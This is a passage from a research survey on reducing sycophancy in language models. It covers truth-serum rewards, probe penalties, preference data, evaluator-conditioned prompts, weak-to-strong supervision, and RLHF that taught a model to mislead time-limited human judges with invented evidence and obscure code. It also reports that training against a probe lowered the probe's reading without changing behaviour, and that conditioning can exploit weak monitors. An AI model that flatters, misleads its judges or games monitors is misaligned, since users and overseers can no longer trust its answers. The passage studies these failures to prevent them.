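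## Rewards designed to replace human approval

Consistency training copies the model's uncued answer without checking it. Other researchers have kept reinforcement learning and changed the reward so that it depends on more than which answers people like. One proposal scores a model's answers against one another, using a method Dražen Prelec published in *Science* in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check.

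### Paying for answers that are more common than predicted

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how many respondents will give each answer. A respondent who gives answer k earns

score = log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is this respondent's own prediction for answer j. The first term, the information score, is positive when an answer is more common than the group predicted. The second, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The weight α sets the relative importance of the two terms, and the group's scores add up to zero when α is 1.

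Suppose five people say whether the patient with the invented infection can safely stop the tablets on the third day. Three say no and predict that 50% will say no. Two say yes and predict that 30% will say no. The geometric means of the predictions are 41% for "no" and 57% for "yes", and the actual shares of answers are 60% and 40%.

| Respondents | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
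|---|---|---|---|
| Three who say no | +0.39 | −0.02 | +0.37 |
| Two who say yes | −0.36 | −0.19 | −0.55 |

"No" scores higher here because it was more common than predicted, not because it won the vote. If all five had predicted that 80% would say no, the information score would have been −0.29 for "no" and +0.69 for "yes".

An honest answer can have a higher expected score under this scheme because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone knows that either 70% or 30% of a large population holds the view "yes", and that both are equally likely. A person who holds it thinks 70% is more likely and predicts that 58% will say yes. A person who doesn't hold it predicts 42%. If the true share is 70%, the geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 53%, so "yes" scores 0.28 and "no" scores −0.43. If the true share is 30%, the two scores swap. Someone who holds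 the view "yes" therefore expects to score 0.07 by saying "yes" and −0.22 by saying "no". Their prediction score doesn't depend on which answer they give.

Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while the others are honest. For this to hold, respondents must use Bayes' rule and want the highest score. They must start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be spread, though the surveyor needn't know those beliefs. Their opinions must be independent draws from the population, and people with different opinions must have different expectations about what others think. The population must also be large, since honesty may not be an equilibrium with as few as three respondents.

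Honesty is not the only equilibrium. On a yes/no question, a group whose members all state the opposite of what they think earns the same reward as an honest group.

### Sixty-four answers from one model

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, published in August 2026, uses the truth serum as a training reward. For each question, the model writes 64 responses to the same prompt, which includes a user's opinion. Each response gives an answer, true or false, and predicts the percentage of people who would answer "true". The truth serum scores each response by treating the other 63 as fellow respondents. Training then makes responses that outscore the rest of their group more likely, without using the correct answer.

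The paper assumes that each response either reports the model's own view or, with some fixed probability, repeats the user's. It proves that in a large enough group, repeating the user's view earns a lower average reward than reporting the model's own. It does not prove that training on this reward makes the model less sycophantic.

The main experiment trained SmolLM3-3B on the same true/false questions as the researchers' test of synthetic-data tuning. The share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the user gave an opinion and fell by two percentage points when the user didn't. The table compares this method with the others, all of which need correct answers for training. Pinpoint tuning adjusts only the attention heads that appear to cause sycophancy. SMART is the reinforcement learning method from *Sycophancy Mitigation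 Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*.

| Method | Answers that still change | Accuracy gain with an opinion present | Training compute (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | 4% | 13 points | 9.4 |
| Synthetic data | 1% | 22 points | 0.1 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3% | 19 points | 0.1 |
| SMART | 17% | 0 points | 1.1, second stage only |
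| Same training, rewarding correct answers | 5% | 17 points | 6.9 |

With one training run per method and 100 test questions, the differences between the best methods may be noise. Synthetic data did at least as well as the truth serum with about one eightieth of the compute, so the truth serum makes sense mainly where correct answers are scarce. Pinpoint tuning was fragile. Its accuracy on prompts containing an opinion fell by 12 points when the prompt also asked for a prediction.

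The result didn't carry over well to other models of similar size. Sycophancy rose by one to three points on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. It fell by nine points on Phi-3-mini, but the researchers picked that version by hand. Their automatic rule had selected a version that had stopped responding to the question, so it gave the same answers with and without the opinion. In another test, where a user pushed back over five turns, all five models held out longer, but the gain was statistically significant for only three.

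### Whether the reward favours a truthful reporter

Asking for an answer and a forecast separately helps test whether a model reports truthfully, but it exposes imitation only of the people whose answers the model is forecasting. In the antibiotic case, a truthful reporter can say that seven days is enough and predict that few people would agree. A model that imitates the general public would give the public's answer in both places. But a model that simulates a doctor could answer "fourteen days" and correctly predict that many patients would stop on the third day.

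The reward does not favour the truthful reporter over the doctor simulator either. Suppose all 64 responses come from a truthful reporter, say that seven days is enough, and predict that 10% of people would agree. Each scores +2.30 for information and −2.30 for prediction, a total of zero. If all 64 come from a doctor simulator and say fourteen days, each also scores zero, whatever forecast they share. Training changes nothing when every response scores the same, so each model keeps its answer.

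The reward can change a model's answers only on questions where its 64 responses disagree. Suppose 40% of the responses say seven days and 60% say fourteen, and all of them predict that 20% will say seven. The seven-day answers score 0.69 for information and the fourteen-day answers score −0.29, so training moves the model towards what the trials found. This is the most hopeful case, because the model's forecast takes account of the common opinion and the reward favours the answer that is more common than forecast. But if 80% of responses say fourteen days and the model predicts 60%, the same formula rewards fourteen days, the textbook answer.

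Training may also make the forecast less accurate, and the hopeful case depends on that forecast. The prompt asks what percentage of *people* would say "true", but the reward compares the prediction with the 64 responses. If 60% of them say seven days, a response that correctly predicts only 20% of people would agree loses 0.38, while one that predicts 60% loses nothing. A model could learn to report its own answers as public opinion. The researchers treat human opinion as a stand-in for the group's answers and acknowledge that they did not verify this assumption.

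The theory does not address where the model's own view comes from. It defines that view as the "truthful belief" left by earlier training and assumes the sampled answers are drawn from it. A model simulating a doctor could meet the same conditions, with its answers drawn from what the imagined doctor would say. The researchers acknowledge that their results "say nothing about correctness" and that the reward would preserve a mistaken belief.

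It isn't clear that the theory explains the fall in sycophancy. When the researchers rewarded only the prediction, sycophancy still fell by 14 points, and they could not say why. When they rewarded only the information score, the model collapsed into giving a single answer. They also tried other schemes from the same family. Robust BTS, which guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium even in small groups, raised sycophancy by 11 points. Peer Truth Serum, which has a weaker guarantee and requires no prediction, lowered it by 15. The researchers conjecture that what matters is rewarding rarer answers more, though noisier scores might also explain why Robust BTS failed. If they are right, the training reduced sycophancy because the user's answer had become too common in the group, and the fall is little evidence that the model became sincere.

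### Subtracting a sycophancy score

An earlier attempt kept the reward learned from preference comparisons and subtracted a penalty. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, on the reward model that scores responses during RLHF. The corrected reward for a response t is

R̂(t) = R(t) − λ · S(t),

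where R is the original reward, S is the probe's sycophancy score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose λ so that, among responses to the same poem, the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward.

They trained the probe on 398 examples labelled as sycophantic or not. These covered opinions about language research, the sentiment of film reviews, open questions and comments on poems. A probe trained only on opinions had learned to penalize all agreement, so for the film reviews they labelled an answer sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong. They also filtered the reviews much as Wei and colleagues had filtered their claims. The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

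To test the penalty, the researchers had a model comment on each poem with no opinion in the prompt, with "I really like the poem" and with "I really dislike the poem". The model wrote up to 32 versions of each comment, and a reward model picked the highest-scoring one. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. With the reward model UltraRM, choosing from more versions made the comments follow the user's stated opinion more closely without the penalty and less closely with it. A second reward model, Starling-RM, already reduced this tendency to follow the user's opinion without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

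If the probe worked perfectly, the corrected reward would resemble the approval of a labeller who could not be flattered. That is a better labeller, so Christiano and colleagues' argument applies to it too. The penalty wouldn't correct the error of a labeller who believes the answer is fourteen days, because answering "fourteen days" to a neutral question shows no deference to a user.

Papadatos and Freedman only selected among responses from an unchanged model. Training a model against a probe could teach it to lower the probe's reading without changing its behaviour. In the Stanford student project *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, Carneiro added such a probe to a reinforcement learning reward. The probe's reading fell more than one standard deviation below its baseline, but a language model judge found no significant change in how deferential the answers were.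 Carneiro tested one model on one task and does not claim that probe penalties fail in general.

### Sycophancy in data that contains none

Both methods leave the model with whatever it learned earlier from preference data, and cleaning that data may not help. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released their training data and a checkpoint from each stage. The researchers asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." The model dropped its correct answer 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 31.6% of the time after DPO.

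In almost half of the preference pairs, one teacher model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred response and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected response. The large model gave in to challenges 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6%. When Blank and colleagues trained the model on these pairs alone, its rate of giving in rose to more than a third. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

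DPO seems to have taught the student the difference between its teachers. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the sycophancy rate to only 21.3%, while six other methods that contrast preferred with rejected responses raised it at least as much as DPO. This also helps explain why studies disagree about whether preference training causes sycophancy. Tülu-3-8B's developers drew both preferred and rejected responses from a large pool of models, and its sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% after DPO. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt its preference data with the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%.

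OLMo's preference data contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and only 11 of them involved a user correcting a fact. None showed the model abandoning a correct answer to please the user. A language model judge found slightly less agreement with the user in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. When exactly one response endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

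Blank and colleagues also tried to filter out the examples responsible. They measured how DPO had changed the model's activations on the challenge questions, then removed the training pairs that pointed most strongly in the same direction. Removing up to 60,000 pairs did not solve the problem. Training on random subsets showed that about 75,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect. The tendency seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset rather than concentrated in a small group of examples that could be deleted.

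The increase depends on how the user objects. When the challenge named a specific wrong option, as in "That's wrong, the answer is B!", OLMo gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. On these challenges, the large Qwen model was slightly less sycophantic than the small one, at 54.0% against 59.1%. Blank and colleagues say this does not affect their conclusions, which rest on comparisons between models. They found that a tendency to abandon an answer under general pressure passes from teacher to student, but the evidence that agreement with a stated opinion passes the same way is weaker.

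Developers who delete flattering responses from preference data could therefore still end up with a more sycophantic model. Blank and colleagues suggest drawing preferred and rejected responses from models with similar sycophancy rates. Reversing the labels isn't a practical fix. It cut the student's accuracy on the full question set from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because the student often stopped giving a readable answer.

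A tendency to give the textbook answer might spread through preference data in the same way, though Blank and colleagues did not test this. If a teacher model always answered as a careful doctor would, its student could learn the habit from responses about cookery or computer code, where no reviewer would think to look for it. The truth serum has no teacher, so it avoids this risk, but it would remove an inherited habit only on questions where the student's own answers still disagreed with each other.

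## Training a model to answer for a stricter evaluator

Developers can also leave a flawed reward unchanged and tell the model about the flaw. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, which Alec Harris, Kasey Corra, Archie Chaudhury and Yixiong Hao published in August 2026, adds a line to every training prompt describing the evaluator who will judge the answer. At deployment, developers describe a better evaluator than any in training, hoping the model will answer to that higher standard. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, they build an evaluation simulator on purpose and then choose whom it simulates. The method made a small model much less sycophantic, so a model can become less sycophantic without becoming a truthful reporter.

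### Describing the evaluator in the prompt

Like Christiano and colleagues, Harris and colleagues expect a model to learn predictable bias in its labels, although some experiments with weaker supervisors suggest that it may not learn scattered errors. Describing the evaluator lets the model attribute the bias to that evaluator. If rewards for flattery always come with the description of an easily swayed evaluator, the model can learn to flatter that kind of evaluator without learning to flatter everyone.

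The closest existing method is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour and developers remove the request afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the method on sycophancy, among other behaviours. An earlier forum post by Harris and colleagues, *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors*, argues that inoculation requires developers to know in advance what the model will do wrong, while the post's own method only requires them to know how they judge its answers. The post leaves a direct comparison to later work.

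### The addition experiment

The main sycophancy test uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. A user asks it to check a one-digit addition, and it must reply "You are correct" or "You are incorrect" without reasoning first. Half of the users' answers are right, and the others are off by up to three.

For each training prompt, a program picks the evaluator's suggestibility, a number s between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt shows s as a percentage of its maximum, so 0.5 appears as 33%, 1 as 67% and 1.5 as 100%. Reinforcement learning then uses these rewards, shown for two example values of s.

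| User's answer | Model's reply | Reward | If s = 0.6 (40%) | If s = 1.4 (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "You are incorrect" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | "You are correct" | s | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Right | "You are correct" | The larger of 1 and s | 1 | 1.4 |
| Right | "You are incorrect" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the user is wrong, the model earns more by saying so if s is below 1 and by agreeing if s is above 1. A model that can see the percentage therefore does best by checking the sum when the percentage is below 67% and agreeing with the user, right or wrong, when it is above 67%.

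A model that can't see the percentage earns no more reward on average by doing the sums than by telling every user "You are correct." Since s averages 1, wrongly agreeing earns 1 on average, the same as correcting the user.

Harris and colleagues trained nine copies of the model with the true percentages, nine with no description, and nine with shuffled percentages unrelated to the reward. They then tested every copy with the percentage set to 0%, lower than any percentage used in training. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

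| Training | Wrongful agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description | 47.9% (2.3) | 51.5% (2.8) |
| Shuffled percentages | 47.6% (5.0) | 48.4% (5.6) |
| True percentages | 21.6% (15.8) | 73.8% (19.3) |

The untuned model's two figures add up to 100%, so wrongful agreement appears to be measured as a share of all answers. If so, the untuned model accepted about 95% of the wrong sums, and training with true percentages reduced this to about 43%. The shuffled control matters because a prompt that mentions a strict evaluator might make any model more careful. In this experiment, such a prompt made no difference unless the model had learned what the percentage meant.

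The standard deviation is large because six of the nine copies learned to follow the percentage, while the other three kept the original model's tendency to agree. If those three ended near where they started, the six successful copies must have averaged roughly 10% wrongful agreement.

The method also needed a lot of adjustment to work on this task. The forum post lists changes that helped, including writing suggestibility as a percentage, putting it in bold, and adding a bonus for continuing to try both replies so that the model didn't settle early on one that ignored the description. During training, Harris and colleagues checked progress at 17%, inside the held-out range, and used the result to choose which version to keep. The held-out range therefore had some influence on the models they tested.

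The model didn't have to learn anything new about stricter evaluators. The best policy at 0% is to check the sum, which is also the best policy between 33% and 67%, and the model had practised it often in that range. A developer could have dropped every training example above 67% and trained without descriptions, since correcting the user would then always have earned more reward. Neither experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* includes that comparison. The forum post concedes that the method is more useful when stricter descriptions keep improving behaviour beyond what the best evaluator available in training would produce, and it gives the political experiment as a better example.

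### Political even-handedness

In the second experiment, every training example was biased. The examples came from 3,240 pairs of political prompts, each pair covering opposite positions on one subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them in the voice of a strong progressive, moderate progressive, moderate conservative or strong conservative, making good cases for positions that character favoured and weak ones for those the character opposed. Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these answers, using prompts that named the matching editorial perspective. They then tested it on 1,350 new pairs with a perspective it had never seen, "UNBIASED", which the prompt defined as treating all political views with equal rigour. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally good.

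The model was even-handed on 64.8% of pairs, compared with 49.8% for a copy trained without descriptions and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. It also refused 0.5% of prompts, compared with 3.8% for the copy without descriptions. But the untuned model, given the same "UNBIASED" instruction, was even-handed on 82.0% of pairs, although it refused 8.7% of prompts. Training on biased text had lowered the model's even-handedness by 32 points, and the method recovered 15 of them.

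A reader of the forum post objected to an earlier version of this experiment on the same grounds, saying that it only restored an ability the training had destroyed. The researchers agreed. They had exaggerated the bias so that an effect would show up with little computing power, and they wanted to know what a developer could do if every available article were slanted. They also warn in the paper that the judge and teacher come from the same family of models, so the judge may favour text that resembles the teacher's.

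Responding to "UNBIASED" may not take a model far beyond its training data, either. The training voices came from both sides, so a model could score fairly well by writing something between them. The researchers describe this as interpolating between left and right while extrapolating from more bias to less. As with Wei and colleagues' opinion questions, there is no answer key to show whether the model was reporting its own assessment or imagining a fair-minded editor.

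### Changing the description

Harris and colleagues then kept the questions the same and varied the description. In the addition task, they tried eleven percentages from 0% to 100%. The copies trained with true percentages agreed with wrong sums least often when the description was strict, and more often as it became more permissive. The other copies agreed with wrong sums at a high rate whatever the percentage. In the political task, the model trained with matching descriptions also followed the description more closely than the shuffled control did, and its answers were most even-handed under "UNBIASED".

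A truthful reporter would give the same verdict on 3 + 4 = 8 whoever was marking it. These models changed their verdict because the reward trained them to, so the sweep confirms that the method worked as designed. Running the same sweep on a model that hadn't been trained this way would be more informative. Even if that model's verdicts stayed the same, that wouldn't establish honesty, since the copies trained without descriptions were consistent but almost always misjudged the incorrect sums.

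In the earlier version of the addition experiment, wrongful agreement fell nearly to zero as the percentage dropped, then rose slightly at the strictest settings, close to 0%. The researchers weren't sure why, but suggested that the model's learning might weaken as descriptions move further from those in training. If that is right, describing a perfect evaluator could work less well than describing a very good one.

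The sweep also shows a risk in the method, because writing "100%" in the prompt can make a successfully trained copy flatter again. A commenter on the forum post worried that the training would make models better at exploiting weak monitors. The paper's ethics statement warns that someone could use the method to optimize behaviour under weak oversight while leaving hidden faults in place.

### What an ideal evaluator would accept

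There is a good argument that answering for an ideal evaluator amounts to telling the truth. If the evaluator never makes a mistake, the model's best guess about the verdict is also its best guess about the facts. To predict that verdict, the model would have to use everything it has worked out, including things no person knows. Harris and colleagues hope to reach a model's latent knowledge in this way.

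The argument works only if the model takes the description literally. In the invented infection example, suppose developers train a model on feedback from an ordinary patient, a careful annotator and an expert with references, each described in the prompt. At deployment, they describe an evaluator who makes no mistakes. The patient takes the heartburn drug, and only the model has noticed that such patients need longer treatment. Two models that behaved identically in training could now give different answers, depending on how literally they take the description.

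| Evaluator in the prompt | Model that imagines a person | Model that takes the description literally |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patient | Stop now | Stop now |
| Careful annotator | Fourteen days | Fourteen days |
| Expert with references | Seven days | Seven days |
| Evaluator who makes no mistakes | Seven days | Longer than seven days |

The first model is a better-informed human simulator. It has learned to simulate better and better doctors, up to one who has read every published trial. The second model gives the truthful reporter's answer under the last description, but it isn't a truthful reporter in general, because it will still approve of stopping early if the prompt describes a patient as the judge. The judges of the Alignment Research Center's contest had the same doubt about training on a numbered series of evaluators and then asking for a number beyond the series.

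Like Wei and colleagues' false sums, the addition experiment can't show which model the training produces, because any careful evaluator knows the answers. The percentage in that experiment measures only how much an evaluator rewards agreement and not gaps in its knowledge, since the simulated evaluator always knows the right answer. A doctor with an outdated textbook could have a suggestibility of 0% and still mark "fourteen days" as correct.

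Harris and colleagues raise two objections themselves. One is that a model may not believe in an evaluator better than any that exists. It might treat the description as a clue to the real marking process and answer for that process instead. They reply that even a hypothetical description gives the model some information about an evaluator it is otherwise unsure of, so it should take the description seriously to some extent. They remain uncertain about this, and their reply is not enough for the heartburn case. A model could take "makes no mistakes" seriously enough to be very careful and still never consider an evaluator who knew something no doctor knew.

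There is also some evidence that models don't always believe what a prompt tells them about their situation. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* reports that models still showed signs of suspecting a test after researchers had told them they were in real use. It interprets some of the changes in models' behaviour during tests as sycophancy towards AI researchers. If that is right, telling a model that a strict researcher will judge its answers may just lead it to try to please the researcher instead.

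The other objection is that developers will describe their evaluators wrongly and the model will learn from the errors. Harris and colleagues answer that it is easier to describe how one gives feedback than to give feedback that captures what one wants. That seems right for flaws people know about, such as a weakness for flattery, but it is much less convincing for flaws they don't know about. Doctors who believe fourteen days is correct would describe their marking as accurate, so the model would see "accurate" alongside rewards for "fourteen days" and learn that an accurate evaluator accepts that answer. A stricter description at deployment would then rely on that mistaken meaning of "accurate".

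The wording of the description matters too. In a forum comment, Harris suggests that developers could ask a deployed model to follow its constitution, the developer's written principles for the model, as judged by a team of alignment researchers. This explicitly asks the model to imagine people, so it might well limit its answers to what those people could know. A description such as "later measurements will decide whether this answer is right" doesn't mention people, but a model trained only on human verdicts might still read it as referring to people.

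The forum post describes a planned experiment in which models of different sizes, or with different amounts of time to think, would check computer code. The description would tell the model being trained how capable its checker was. Some bugs would be beyond every checker used in training, so the experiment could show whether a model describes a bug that only a better checker would find. When a reader asked for stronger evidence, the researchers replied that no experiment could prove the method gets more out of a model than good evaluators would have, because the proof would require evaluators that the method assumes nobody has. They plan instead to simulate lacking good data by leaving some of theirs out of training and using it only for the test.

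## Whether strong models copy their supervisors' mistakes

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* assumes that a model will learn the predictable part of its labellers' bias. Researchers can test this by training a capable model on labels they know to be flawed, then checking its answers against correct ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did this at OpenAI by training a language model on labels from a much smaller one. The larger model was usually more accurate than its supervisor, but it repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes.

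### A small model teaches a large one

Each comparison involved three models.

1. The researchers fine-tuned a small pre-trained model on correct labels and had it label a fresh set of questions. This is the weak supervisor.
2. They fine-tuned a large pre-trained model on the supervisor's labels. This is the student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

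Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

A PGR of 1 means the flawed labels did no harm, and a PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor. In a side experiment on photographs, AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised a newer network. AlexNet got 56.6% right, the student 60.7% and the ceiling model 63.7%, so the student recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 points between AlexNet and the ceiling, or about 58%. A stronger student reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so it recovered only 42% of a larger gap.

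The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 yes/no language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
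| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the replies without their rankings |

The last task used the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, so it is the closest to the training that makes assistants sycophantic. It also gave the worst results.

A high PGR shows that the student has not merely copied its supervisor, but it doesn't show that the student reports what it takes to be true. The ceiling model also learned from labels, most of them supplied by people. In the preference task, the correct answer is whichever reply a person chose. A student could therefore score a perfect 1 by ignoring its weak supervisor and answering as a careful annotator would. Chess is a better test in this respect, because the best move doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

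Burns and colleagues raise a related worry. The students had probably read many similar questions and answers during pre-training, whereas a future model's most valuable knowledge may be something nobody has written down, which could be harder to draw out. The photograph experiment partly addresses this worry, because the newer networks had never trained on labels for any classification task.

### How much the student copies

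Plain fine-tuning rewards the student for matching the supervisor, mistakes included. With unlimited data, the student should learn to imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of 0. The experiments used limited data, but their accuracy curves show the start of this process. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the dataset. Stopping each run at its most accurate point would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task. Developers couldn't do this in practice because finding that point requires correct labels.

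The researchers also counted how often student and supervisor agreed. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes/no questions, a student that always answered correctly would agree with it on exactly those 70. If the two agree on 78, the student must have repeated at least eight of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. On all three tasks, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. Some shared mistakes may not be copies, since both models could find the same question hard.

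Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Larger students know more, which would explain part of this. Burns and colleagues also suspect that pre-trained models are bad at predicting the errors of other, smaller models. They warn that the result may not carry over to human supervisors, because pre-training teaches a language model to predict what people write. If so, their experiments understate the problem of imitation.

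The confidence method in the table changes the student's training target to

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict.

The verdict is the student's current answer rounded to 1 for true or 0 for false. Suppose the supervisor puts the chance that a claim is true at 10% and the student's verdict is "true". With α at 0.75, the highest value used, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1, or about 78%, so the student can keep its answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But, like consistency training, it reinforces the student's existing answer, whether or not that answer is the student's own judgement.

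A student that copies wrong labels may still represent the right answers internally. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained on correct labels to read the original model's activations reached 72% accuracy. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on the weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, which was higher than the accuracy of the fine-tuned model's own answers. So training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations.

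### Scattered slips and predictable errors

A student model is more likely to copy mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose doctors label 1,000 answers about how long to treat various infections, and 200 of the labels are wrong. The table gives three ways this could happen. In the last row, patients state a wrong opinion in 250 of the questions and a right one in the other 750, and the doctors accept 200 of the wrong opinions.

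| Where the 200 wrong labels fall | Labels matched by true answers | Labels matched by the best prediction of the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random, like ticking the wrong box | 800 | 800 |
| All on one infection, where the textbooks are out of date | 800 | 1,000 |
| On questions where the doctor gives in to the patient | 800 | 950 |

All three sets of labels are 80% accurate. A model could memorize the random errors in the first set but couldn't predict new ones, so it does best on new questions by answering correctly. It can predict the errors in the other two sets. The rule "say fourteen days for this infection" matches every label in the second row. In the third, the rule "agree with the patient" matches the labels for all 750 right opinions and 200 of the wrong ones.

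Random errors average out because most labels are still right for each kind of question the model can recognize. Sycophantic errors can average out too. If the doctors had accepted only 100 of the 250 wrong opinions, always giving the true answer would match 900 labels, while always agreeing would match only 850. The mild lean that Sharma and colleagues measured would also average out, except where labellers are almost evenly divided. With more than two possible answers, the right one only needs to be the most common label. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites earlier work in which models still learned the task when wrong labels outnumbered right ones, although they needed more data.

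Burns and colleagues tested the same idea. They trained simple classifiers on a model's activations for science questions, choosing a supervisor that the student could reproduce exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than this supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels. They also tried putting all the errors on the longest prompts, and students learned these errors much faster than those of a real weak model.

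Another of their experiments, designed to make imitation as easy as possible, amounts to training on sycophancy. They added the supervisor's label to every prompt as a stated opinion, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence method. The students learned to repeat the stated opinion, which always matched the label, unlike the professor's opinion in Wei and colleagues' data. Because every prompt included an opinion, the experiment doesn't show how the students would have answered without one.

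Where the errors fall relative to the model's own knowledge matters as well. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, measures this with

δ = Cov(L, M) / Var(M),

where L is 1 if the label is wrong and M is 1 if the untrained model would get the question wrong. This works out as the labels' error rate on questions the model gets wrong, minus their error rate on questions it gets right. Suppose a model gets a quarter of the questions wrong. Labels that are wrong 20% of the time everywhere have a δ of 0. Labels that are wrong on 65% of the model's mistakes and on 5% of the rest are also wrong 20% of the time overall, but their δ is 0.6, and they tend to confirm the model's existing errors.

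*SIMIT* uses δ because reinforcing a model's mistakes makes it less accurate. For honesty, a negative δ is more concerning, because the labels are then wrong mainly where the model is right, and training rewards the model for saying things it believes are false. Doctors make this kind of error when they teach fourteen days to a model that has learned from the newer trials.

Random errors hurt performance when there are few examples. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) had pre-trained Llama models label data, then built a second set of labels with the same accuracy but randomly placed errors. Prompts with the models' own labels always gave substantially better results than prompts with the randomly perturbed ones. The researchers suspect that the models' own labels fit their understanding of the task better. A model would probably have made many of those errors anyway, so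 they conflict little with what it has learned.

### Judges with three minutes

A student that imitates labels can only repeat its supervisor's mistakes, but reinforcement learning also lets a model search for answers that cause the supervisor to make new ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with paid human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem, and judges with Python experience had ten minutes to check it. The correct answers came from people without time limits in the first task and from the benchmark's full set of program tests in the second.

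The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One had learned from people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and the other from earlier human judgements of this task. The programming model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that judges mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in judges' approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
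|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Passage questions, same-task judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The judges used the full three minutes on passage questions before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they were not trying less hard. After training, the model backed its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and kept its arguments consistent. Its wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the judges thought to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model was correct more often and its wrong answers misled judges far less often.

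*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, criticizes these results. They inspected the code and found that it cut each story to a few hundred tokens before the model received it. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward models never received the story, so they could score only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

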